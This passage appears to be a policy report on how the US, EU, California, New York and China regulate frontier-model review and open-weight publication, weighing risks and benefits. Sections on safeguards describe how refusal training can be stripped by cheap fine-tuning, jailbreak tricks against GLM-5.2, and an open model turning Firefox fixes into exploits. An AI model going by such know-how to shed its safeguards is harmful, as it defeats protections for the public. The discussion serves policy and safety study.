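Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests than for the review procedure. Attackers would learn little from knowing how long a review takes, who makes the decision or whether a developer can object to it, but customers and smaller developers would find this information useful. For example, a Frankfurt bank deciding whether to build its systems on an American model would want to know how likely the US government is to delay the next version or withdraw the current one.

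### Is this a licensing system?

Conner describes the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* is more direct, calling the Fable order the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed. The administration says the framework is voluntary. To compare these claims, it helps to list what makes a rule a licence:

- The law forbids an activity unless an official permits it.
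- The official considers each case and can refuse.
- The official can attach conditions to the permission.
- The official can take the permission back.
- Anyone who goes ahead without permission faces a penalty.

Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal make a licensing system fairer, but a government can run one without them. The framework's secrecy is therefore not evidence for or against it being a licence.

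| | Order to Anthropic, 12 June | Framework, as Order 14409 describes it | Limited release of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the activity forbidden without permission? | Yes, for use by foreigners | No | No known legal bar |
| Can an official refuse? | Yes | An official can designate a model as covered but not block it | Officials could ask OpenAI to wait |
| Can the permission carry conditions? | Yes | The order provides only for agreed terms | OpenAI accepted limits on who got access |
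| Can an official take it back? | Yes | There is no permission to take back | Officials could make another request |
| Is there a penalty? | Yes, criminal and civil | No | None known |

The letter to Anthropic clearly required a licence, but only for foreigners' use of two models, not for the release of models in general. The executive order's framework does not require one. The GPT-5.6 release falls in between, because OpenAI acted as if it needed permission although, as far as outsiders can tell, the law didn't require it.

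The "de facto" claim therefore depends on what would happen to a developer that refused. HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the framework, and Anthropic's experience supports this. Anthropic declined the government's request to hold back its models, and the letter followed. But Anthropic had also given the government a preview and worked with it on the risks before the release, and this did not protect it. In that respect the arrangement gives developers less than a licensing system would, because a company can normally rely on a licence until the authority gives a reason for withdrawing it, and completing this review brings no such assurance.

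Some evidence counts against the claim. Anthropic released both models without formal permission, and they were available for three days. The only publicly known order was temporary and rested on doubtful legal authority, and a developer with enough money and patience might defeat the next one in court. The evidence of a licensing system would be stronger if the government had stopped a model from being released at all. If a developer had released a covered model without a review and the government had done nothing, that would count against the claim. Outsiders may not learn of either event, because the tests are classified and is-informed letters are private.

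When a new model is very good at cyberattacks, the review probably works much like a licence for the largest American developers. They have the most to lose from a shutdown, and they deal with the same officials on many other matters. The review is less like a licence for a small company whose models are far below the threshold, or for a foreign developer that runs its models outside the United States and could ignore the request.

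Some members of Congress have proposed giving the government an explicit power to shut models down. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a frontier model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The government could use this power without treating a chatbot's reply as an export, and the provider would not have to find out which of its users were foreign. However, the power would apply only after the damage had happened, whereas in June officials wanted to act before anyone had used Fable 5 in a serious attack.

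## The legal status of publishing model weights

The Commerce Department could force Fable 5 offline within hours because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers. If Anthropic had posted them for anyone to download, it could not have taken the model offline, and American export rules would probably have stopped applying to the weights. Neither American nor European law requires a licence to publish weights, but the EU and some American states impose duties on developers, based largely on how much compute they used in training.

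### What counts as publication

A developer publishes a model's weights when it lets anyone download a complete working copy. It is still publishing them if the download site asks for an email address and accepts everybody, but not if staff approve each applicant.

Publishing a model's weights is only one kind of openness. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat compute, data, source code and model weights as separate components of AI, and a developer can release some and withhold the rest. Someone who has only the weights cannot repeat the training.

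The licence separately covers what people may do with their copies. An open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 lets them use, change and redistribute the model for almost any purpose. Meta's licences for its Llama models let most people download and use the weights, but the largest technology companies need separate permission. The Llama models are open-weight, but many open-source advocates refuse to call them open source.

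In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. The delay gave OpenAI time to look for misuse, but the final release was still irreversible.

Sharing weights with selected partners is not publication, but it can lead to publication. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model. About a week later, someone posted a copy online.

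American export rules and the EU's AI Act have their own tests of openness, and a model can pass one and fail the other.

| Form of release | Can anyone get a copy? | "Published" under US export rules? | Open under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download under Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer also describes the architecture and how to use the model |
| Download under a licence that limits commercial use | Yes | Probably, if users may pass it on freely | No |
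| Copies for approved researchers only | No | No | No |
| Hosted model | No | No | No |

Publication is irreversible because copying is quick. A model with 400 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 400 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can download in under an hour. Anyone who has the file can pass it on, and file-sharing networks don't need a central server that a court could shut down. The developer can change the licence for future downloads. Anthropic installed a better filter on Fable 5, but a developer cannot do that to other people's copies of published weights. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

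### The American exclusion for published software

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover unclassified software or technology that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Posting a file on a public website is one of the listed ways to publish it. The EAR therefore do not require the developer of a published file to check who downloads it or where they live.

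The text does not mention model weights. A lawyer could argue that they are neither software nor technology, but that would not help the government much, because the EAR cover only commodities, software and technology. Weights that were none of these would be outside the regulations.

BIS has made two exceptions under which files stay controlled even when anyone can download them. One covers certain encryption software, and the other covers gun-making files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a similar machine. BIS could try to add a third for the weights of very capable models, and it isn't clear that it would need a new statute to do so. The gun exception is the closer precedent, since weights are also ready for a machine to use.

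BIS's power to act just before a release is less clear. Weights on a company's private servers are still unpublished, so the department could send the developer a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic. The developer would reply that the exclusion protects posting the file. No court appears to have decided the question.

Publication also does not exempt everything people later do with a model. An American engineer may still need a licence to help a Chinese military-intelligence agency adapt open weights, even though the agency could download them without one.

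### Classification 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the only export classification for model weights, 4E091. It covered only the closed weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, with an exception for approved sites in allied countries, and BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications for companies based outside those countries, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The classification also covered weights trained abroad on chips under American jurisdiction.

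The threshold could rise because, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, 4E091 excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If a developer anywhere had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed American model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened an American control by publishing such a model. The exclusion was reasonable, since there is little point in withholding a model from people who can download an equally good one, but training operations are only a rough guide to which model is better.

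The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was most worried about theft, warning that anyone who stole closed weights could copy them and instantly send them anywhere in the world. Published weights can be copied and sent just as easily, but BIS said that not controlling them was consistent with its general practice. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes BIS as saying that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", wording that left BIS room to change its position.

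The classification had little practical effect, since BIS did not enforce it and has now removed it. BIS can still restrict closed weights through an is-informed letter or a rule about a particular use.

### Federal policy on open models

The Diffusion Rule relied partly on a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department. The report recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict the models for the time being. Officials were to collect evidence, decide which signs of danger to watch for, and keep the option of acting later.

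The Trump administration has been more enthusiastic about open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages them, partly because they could become global standards, and leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer. It also proposes better access to compute for academics and start-ups. Neither document is law, so a developer could not rely on either in court if the policy changed.

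The White House kept to this approach in the review framework it showed AI companies in August 2026. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reports that the framework exempts American open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an open model could later come under review if its abilities improved sharply.

As a result, the government reviews closed models, which it could get withdrawn within hours, but exempts open models, which nobody can withdraw. That is defensible only while open models are clearly weaker than closed ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce the risks. Much of the industry has lobbied against restrictions. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that 77 signatories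 backed a letter on open weights, including AMD and eventually OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic or Amazon.

The letter responded to reports that officials might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Export controls had been suggested, but they are a poor fit because they govern what leaves the United States. Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List would limit what Americans could send it, such as chips, but would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation as of mid-October. A 2019 executive order on foreign technology, which the Harvard Law Review describes as aimed at imports, might be a better basis for restricting the use of Chinese models.

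### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, treats publishing a model's weights as deploying it. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. By the time they release a new model of this size, they must publish a report on its intended uses and any restrictions on them.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people. They must explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Penalties can reach $1 million for each violation.

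None of these duties forbids publication. But a large company that publishes weights cannot rely on monitoring users or closing their accounts, so it has to explain in its framework how it will manage the risks without those measures. If it says that it will not publish a model with certain dangerous abilities, that statement can be legally enforced.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped some open releases. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

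### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment could limit how far any of these governments can restrict the publication of model weights. The argument that weights are speech comes from lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s, when the United States required a licence to publish strong encryption software online.

In *Bernstein*, a mathematician challenged the licence requirement because he wanted to publish the source code of his encryption algorithm. An appeals court ruled in 1999 that the code was expressive, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas and check each other's work. The court expressed no view on object code, the version that only a computer reads. It later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent.

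In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court did not strike down the export licence rules for encryption software that Junger had challenged. It told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs an important aim unrelated to suppressing expression and must not restrict much more speech than that aim requires.

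In 2001, a third court used the same test in *Corley*, a case about a program for unlocking DVDs. It upheld a ban on posting the program because the ban targeted what the code made a computer do. *The Open Weight Paradox* is therefore wrong to suggest that licensing the publication of code always faces strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a government to pass.

Supporters of open weights can argue that researchers publish them for much the same reasons that Bernstein published code. Other scientists need the weights to check a result or study how a model works. An essay in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech", protected by strict scrutiny, because they are models of human expression.

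The main counter-argument is that weights work as a machine. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts them with source code, which people use to express ideas to one another. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that humans neither write weights nor can read them. Leading specialists took months to begin to understand how one medium-sized model works. On this view, a safety law restricts weights because of what they do, and even source code could be restricted on that basis.

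A separate dispute concerns whether a model's answers are speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that they are. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026), the legal scholar Alexander Tsesis disagrees because a language model has no mind behind its words. This dispute has limited bearing on weights, because a ban on publishing the file would leave the developer free to offer the same answers through a hosted model.

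The most useful recent decision concerns printable guns. Defense Distributed, a company, challenged a New Jersey law against giving unlicensed residents files for making firearms. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but only when the law restricts a use of it that communicates ideas, so purely functional code is not covered. She rejected the analogy to a musical score because a score cannot perform a task just by existing. She also noted that kicking someone in the shins is not protected speech, even though it is an excellent way to explain shin-kicking. The company lost because it had not shown what its files expressed.

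Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as a partial gain for technology companies because the court accepted that some code is protected. For weights, the result might depend on the publisher. A university laboratory that posts a small model with a paper, so that others can test its findings, has a better claim to protection than a company that posts a large one to attract customers. Even the laboratory would have to address the fact that most people download weights to run them.

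Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey's response was due on 11 September (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). The Supreme Court has never decided whether weights are speech. The functional argument seems stronger for the file itself, but a government that required permission before publication would take a considerable legal risk.

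### What a licensing scheme would need

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they classify limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, whether or not courts treat weights as speech. This is sensible because a court could strike down a scheme without these protections in the first lawsuit.

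The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Applied to weights, they would mean roughly this:

- The law states narrow criteria, so an official cannot refuse a licence because of a developer's politics.
- The official decides within a short, fixed period.
- If the official wants to stop the release, the government goes to court and has to prove its case.
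- The court rules quickly.

The Court has been more lenient when a permit does not depend on what the speaker says. In a 2002 case about rallies in Chicago's parks, it required clear standards and access to a court but not the full *Freedman* procedure. A rule based only on training compute would probably be treated the same way. A rule against models that explain how to make a biological weapon looks more like a restriction on content, though the government would say it was regulating a dangerous capability.

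Export licensing as it now works would have trouble meeting the *Freedman* standard. The letter to Anthropic cited no published criteria and did not explain the danger, and the Export Control Reform Act limits ordinary court challenges. The *Bernstein* court objected to the encryption licences on similar grounds.

Deadlines would be harder to get right for weights than for films. If a censor misses a deadline and a cinema shows the film, a court can still stop later showings, but nobody can undo the release of weights that a developer posts after an official misses a deadline. A licensing law could let the government ask a judge for a short extension if the government showed some evidence of danger. If the tests were classified, as they are under Order 14409, the judge could examine the results in private.

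### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU does not require a licence to publish model weights. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Uploading weights to a public website for download in the EU counts as placing them on the market. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

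Providers of ordinary general-purpose models have four main duties, two of which do not apply to open models.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model below 10^25 operations | Open model above 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
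| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Only above 10^25 operations | No | Yes |

A non-European provider of an open model below the threshold also needs no representative in the EU. To qualify, a provider must let people freely use, change and share the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences limited to research or non-commercial use and those with special terms for companies with many users. This excludes Llama-style licences, so the provider of a model that is free to download can still have all the duties of a closed model's provider.

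The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. At the rate used earlier, a developer with 10,000 H100s would reach it in about 29 days and spend $14 million to $28 million. Many more developers can afford that than a run of 10^26 operations, so EU law covers models that California's does not.

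Some of these duties are hard to apply to published weights. The provider has to protect the model from theft, but this serves no purpose once anyone can download the file. It can limit misuse mostly before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open one this would mean little more than taking down the official copy. A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, would be a stronger deterrent.

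The Commission proposed changes to the act in November 2025, in a package called the digital omnibus. The changes would mainly delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. They would not change the exemptions for open models or the 10^25 threshold.

### China's policy on open releases

China regulates AI services more closely than the publication of model weights. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the mainland public must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, before a chatbot launches, officials test how it answers politically sensitive questions. The rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public.

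Therefore, just posting weights on a foreign website does not seem to require registration. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, must deal with regulators when it opens a chatbot to Chinese users, and so must another company that builds a public service on Kimi's weights. But an exemption in these rules would do little to protect a release that Beijing wanted to stop. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal means or otherwise.

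Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some observers took as an endorsement of open weights. He also called for security and controllability, and for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and security and has not yet decided how to balance them. The phrase about openness dates from a 2017 plan, before modern language models existed, so it cannot be a specific promise about weights.

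There is little public evidence that the government is limiting releases. DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out with open weights, which suggests that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk. Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025, but they have ordinary commercial reasons to do so. Officials could also discourage a release privately, and outsiders would be unable to distinguish this from a company's own decision not to publish.

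Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would make Beijing change its policy, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach a large audience. A serious cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to do so. Officials would also have to weigh the benefits of open models, which bring Chinese developers attention abroad and let users run the software on their own chips while China is short of chips.

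### Three hard cases

The table covers a hypothetical American company with $1 billion in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and posts the weights under an open-source licence. It also covers a user who posts a fine-tuned version of that model, and a thief who posts the weights of a similar closed model.

| Case | US export rules | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
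| The company posts its weights | No licence | Safety framework and risk report | All the systemic-risk duties |
| A user posts a fine-tuned version | No licence | Unclear, but at most the lighter duties | Usually no duties |
| A thief posts closed weights | Unclear | Developer reports the theft if it leads to injury or death | Developer may have to report a serious incident |

In the first case the company is above both thresholds, so it has heavy duties, but it needs no one's permission. It must notify the Commission soon after it knows that training will pass 10^25 operations, which could be months before release. It must publish its California report by the day it posts the weights. The federal review reportedly does not apply. If a Chinese company did the same, the European duties would formally apply, but a fine would be harder to collect from a company with no European business.

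The user in the second case might spend 10^21 operations removing the model's safeguards. On the earlier assumptions, this takes about 700 H100-hours and costs $1,400 to $2,800. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For this model, that is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which would cost more than $90 million, and almost nobody who fine-tunes an open model will reach it.

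California's law is less clear about a user who fine-tunes a model, because it counts fine-tuning together with the original training run. Read literally, it could make the user a frontier developer who has to publish a short report, but the extra duties for large companies would not apply. The defunct 4E091 had its own exemption for fine-tuned versions, and *The Open Weight Paradox* says it covered virtually all of them.

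These rules are sensible for a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to improve its Welsh, but they leave a gap because the original developer has to assess the risks before release, while someone who later makes the model more dangerous usually has no duties under AI law. Ordinary criminal law could still apply if that person meant to help someone commit a crime.

The third case may fall within the EAR's exclusion for published software. The exclusion depends on whether the public can get the file without restrictions on passing it on, and its text does not require the owner's consent. On a literal reading, a thief could take a model outside the regulations by posting it. BIS would probably reply that the owner's restrictions still applied, but it could hardly pursue everyone who had downloaded a copy. While 4E091 existed, the same reading would have meant that the stolen model could raise the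 threshold for everyone else's closed weights.

Theft and hacking laws give prosecutors a much firmer case against the thief. The developer's duties are light in California, where the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks signatories for a first report within five days of a serious security breach. Early warning would not recover the weights, but it would let banks and hospitals strengthen their systems before attackers learned to use the model.

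## The case for and against restricting open-weight releases

Five months after the June order cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 8 December that the model does about as well as Mythos 5 at hacking into three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

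People who want to restrict open-weight releases make four claims: open models will be able to do serious harm, if they can't already; anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards; other defences, such as fixing software flaws, will not be enough; and a restriction would leave fewer people with access to the dangerous abilities. Their argument needs all four to be true, and the evidence is much better for the claim about safeguards than for the claim about access.

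### How far behind are open models?

So far, open models have reached each level of ability some months after closed ones. Raschka (2026) measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using an index that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

On 3 December the best open model was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. These lags grow every day until a better open model appears, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The real lags are longer if AI companies had better models that they had not released.

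Epoch AI estimates that open models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. On its index of hacking ability, the top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare this with 157 and 162 for closed models from March and April, and 171 for the best closed models in October. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Epoch AI counted back from October, but Z.ai had planned to publish the weights at the end of August, so the lag at release was probably four to six months.

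AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached a similar figure in July for Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks, and got as far in the simulated attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

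The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared GLM-5.2 with closed models. On a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 78. The gap may be wider on the private test because that test is harder, but developers can also train on public questions, deliberately or not, which can raise their models' scores. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found that open models lagged by four to six months on nine public tests and by eight to ten months on eight private ones.

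| Measure | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General ability, at release in June 2026 (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Hacking, at release in June 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, at release in November 2026 (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

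Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. In July it scored 32.2 per cent on hacking tests run by CAISI and AISI, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

The lag could also shrink. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But AISI's December tests suggest that the lag in hacking has stayed about the same since July.

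If Mythos 5 was dangerous enough to justify the June order, then a dangerous open model already exists, at least for hacking. There is much less public evidence about biological weapons.

### Do safeguards survive release?

The main safeguard left on a published model is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

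Even unmodified, GLM-5.2 had gaps in its safeguards. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get round its training. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack with no stated malicious motive. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it did not test a version with the safeguards removed.

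Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive tampering, but early results were disappointing. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two published methods and found that small changes to the attack could defeat both.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The finished models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

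This is a real improvement, but the attack that the filtered models withstood used little compute. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the retraining needed about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or less than nine hours on one H100 at the rate used earlier. A well-funded attacker could do far more retraining, though finding enough good text might be harder than paying for the chips. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example from a web search. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, since a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws already has many of the capabilities an attacker needs.

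### How much do attackers gain?

A release matters most if it lets attackers do something they couldn't do before. OpenAI tried to measure this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the larger model to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking, as a skilled attacker might. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models.

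That is a sensible way to test a model, because it doesn't assume that the safeguards will last. But comparison with other open models is a poor basis for deciding what to publish. If a model passes whenever it is no more than slightly more capable than the last open one, a series of small increases will all pass and the total risk will keep rising.

Open models had become much more useful to attackers by October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 analysed Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a harmful website, and the attack would stop working once those people updated Firefox.

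There is less evidence of actual harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing in early October that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Lambert had also suggested that an accidental release of Mythos Preview, the closed Anthropic model that alarmed governments in April, would have been more or less fine. A wave of critical software flaws followed, and some people called it "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it.

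It is encouraging that no disaster has occurred, but two months is a short time. Running a private copy also leaves no records with a provider, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. The October flaws are weak evidence against open models for a similar reason, and also because many of them became public because defenders had found them first.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time to prepare. If only a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw, companies with access to it can fix their software before an open model can find the same flaws. Four to seven months may be enough to fix a browser, which updates itself, but a hospital with old equipment could need years.

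Defending against biological attacks is slower than defending against hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. Companies that make DNA to order can help by screening what customers buy, but not all of them do. The claim that other defences will not be enough is therefore more convincing for biology than for hacking, although there is less evidence that open models are dangerous in biology.

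### The case for openness

Published weights let outsiders examine a model without asking its developer. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers rather than relying on Z.ai's service. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, also needs access to the weights. If Chinese companies kept their best models closed, American and British officials would know less about them.

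Open models are also cheaper, which would save money for attackers as well as legitimate users. AISI estimates that tasks both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with the open model GLM-5.2. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open models, saying that industries of all kinds were already benefiting, including from lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group's members have a commercial interest in cheap models, as do their customers.

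Privacy is a strong reason for a hospital or law firm to use an open model, because it can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' or clients' data to an AI company. The hospital or firm can also adapt the model to its work and keep using the same version for as long as it likes.

Open weights help competition because many companies can offer the same model and customers can switch between them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would favour developers of closed models and let other countries lead in open ones. The industry letter of July 2026, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights with the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. The comparison is fair for innovation but weaker for safety. An open-source developer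 can fix a flaw for everyone who installs the update, but an attacker can keep using a model's old weights after a safer version is released.

The Fable 5 shutdown made independence a much more practical concern. A Frankfurt bank that had built its systems on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of an American order. An open model running on the bank's own servers would have kept working. Some users also have few alternatives to open models. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal.

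But a country that depends on Chinese open models has exchanged one foreign supplier for another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the free models to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, with Chinese companies giving away the weights and selling the products around them. The supply of new models could also stop. Beijing announced draft export controls in October 2026. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, treats the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open models and examines what this would mean for countries that want control over their own AI. These countries could keep the models they had already downloaded, but the models would soon be out of date.

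Many of these benefits do not require the most capable models. A rule that applied only to models as good at hacking as Mythos 5 would not affect the cassava model or most of the research and cost savings. But small models keep improving. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models of no more than a year earlier. A fixed limit on ability would therefore eventually cover models that run on a laptop.

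### Measures short of a ban

The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open models in the summer of 2026 but did not ban them. Anthropic, which some had accused of wanting a ban, said it had never asked for one. Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them.

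Governments and companies have several milder options.

| Measure | Who must act | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | Misuse of the weights during the delay | Misuse afterwards |
| Testing before publication | The developer and an outside tester; a government, if it is to be compulsory | The release of a model that fails | Releases from countries without the rule, and dangers nobody tested for |
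| Limits on hosting | Cloud companies and download sites | Easy use by the public | Use of private copies |
| Procurement ban on Chinese models | Legislators and government buyers | Risks to the government's own systems | Use by anyone else |
| Entity List | The Commerce Department and other agencies | Licensed American goods reaching the developer | Downloads of its models |
| Action against distillation | Providers of closed models, with government help | Some copying of closed models | Other ways of improving an open model |

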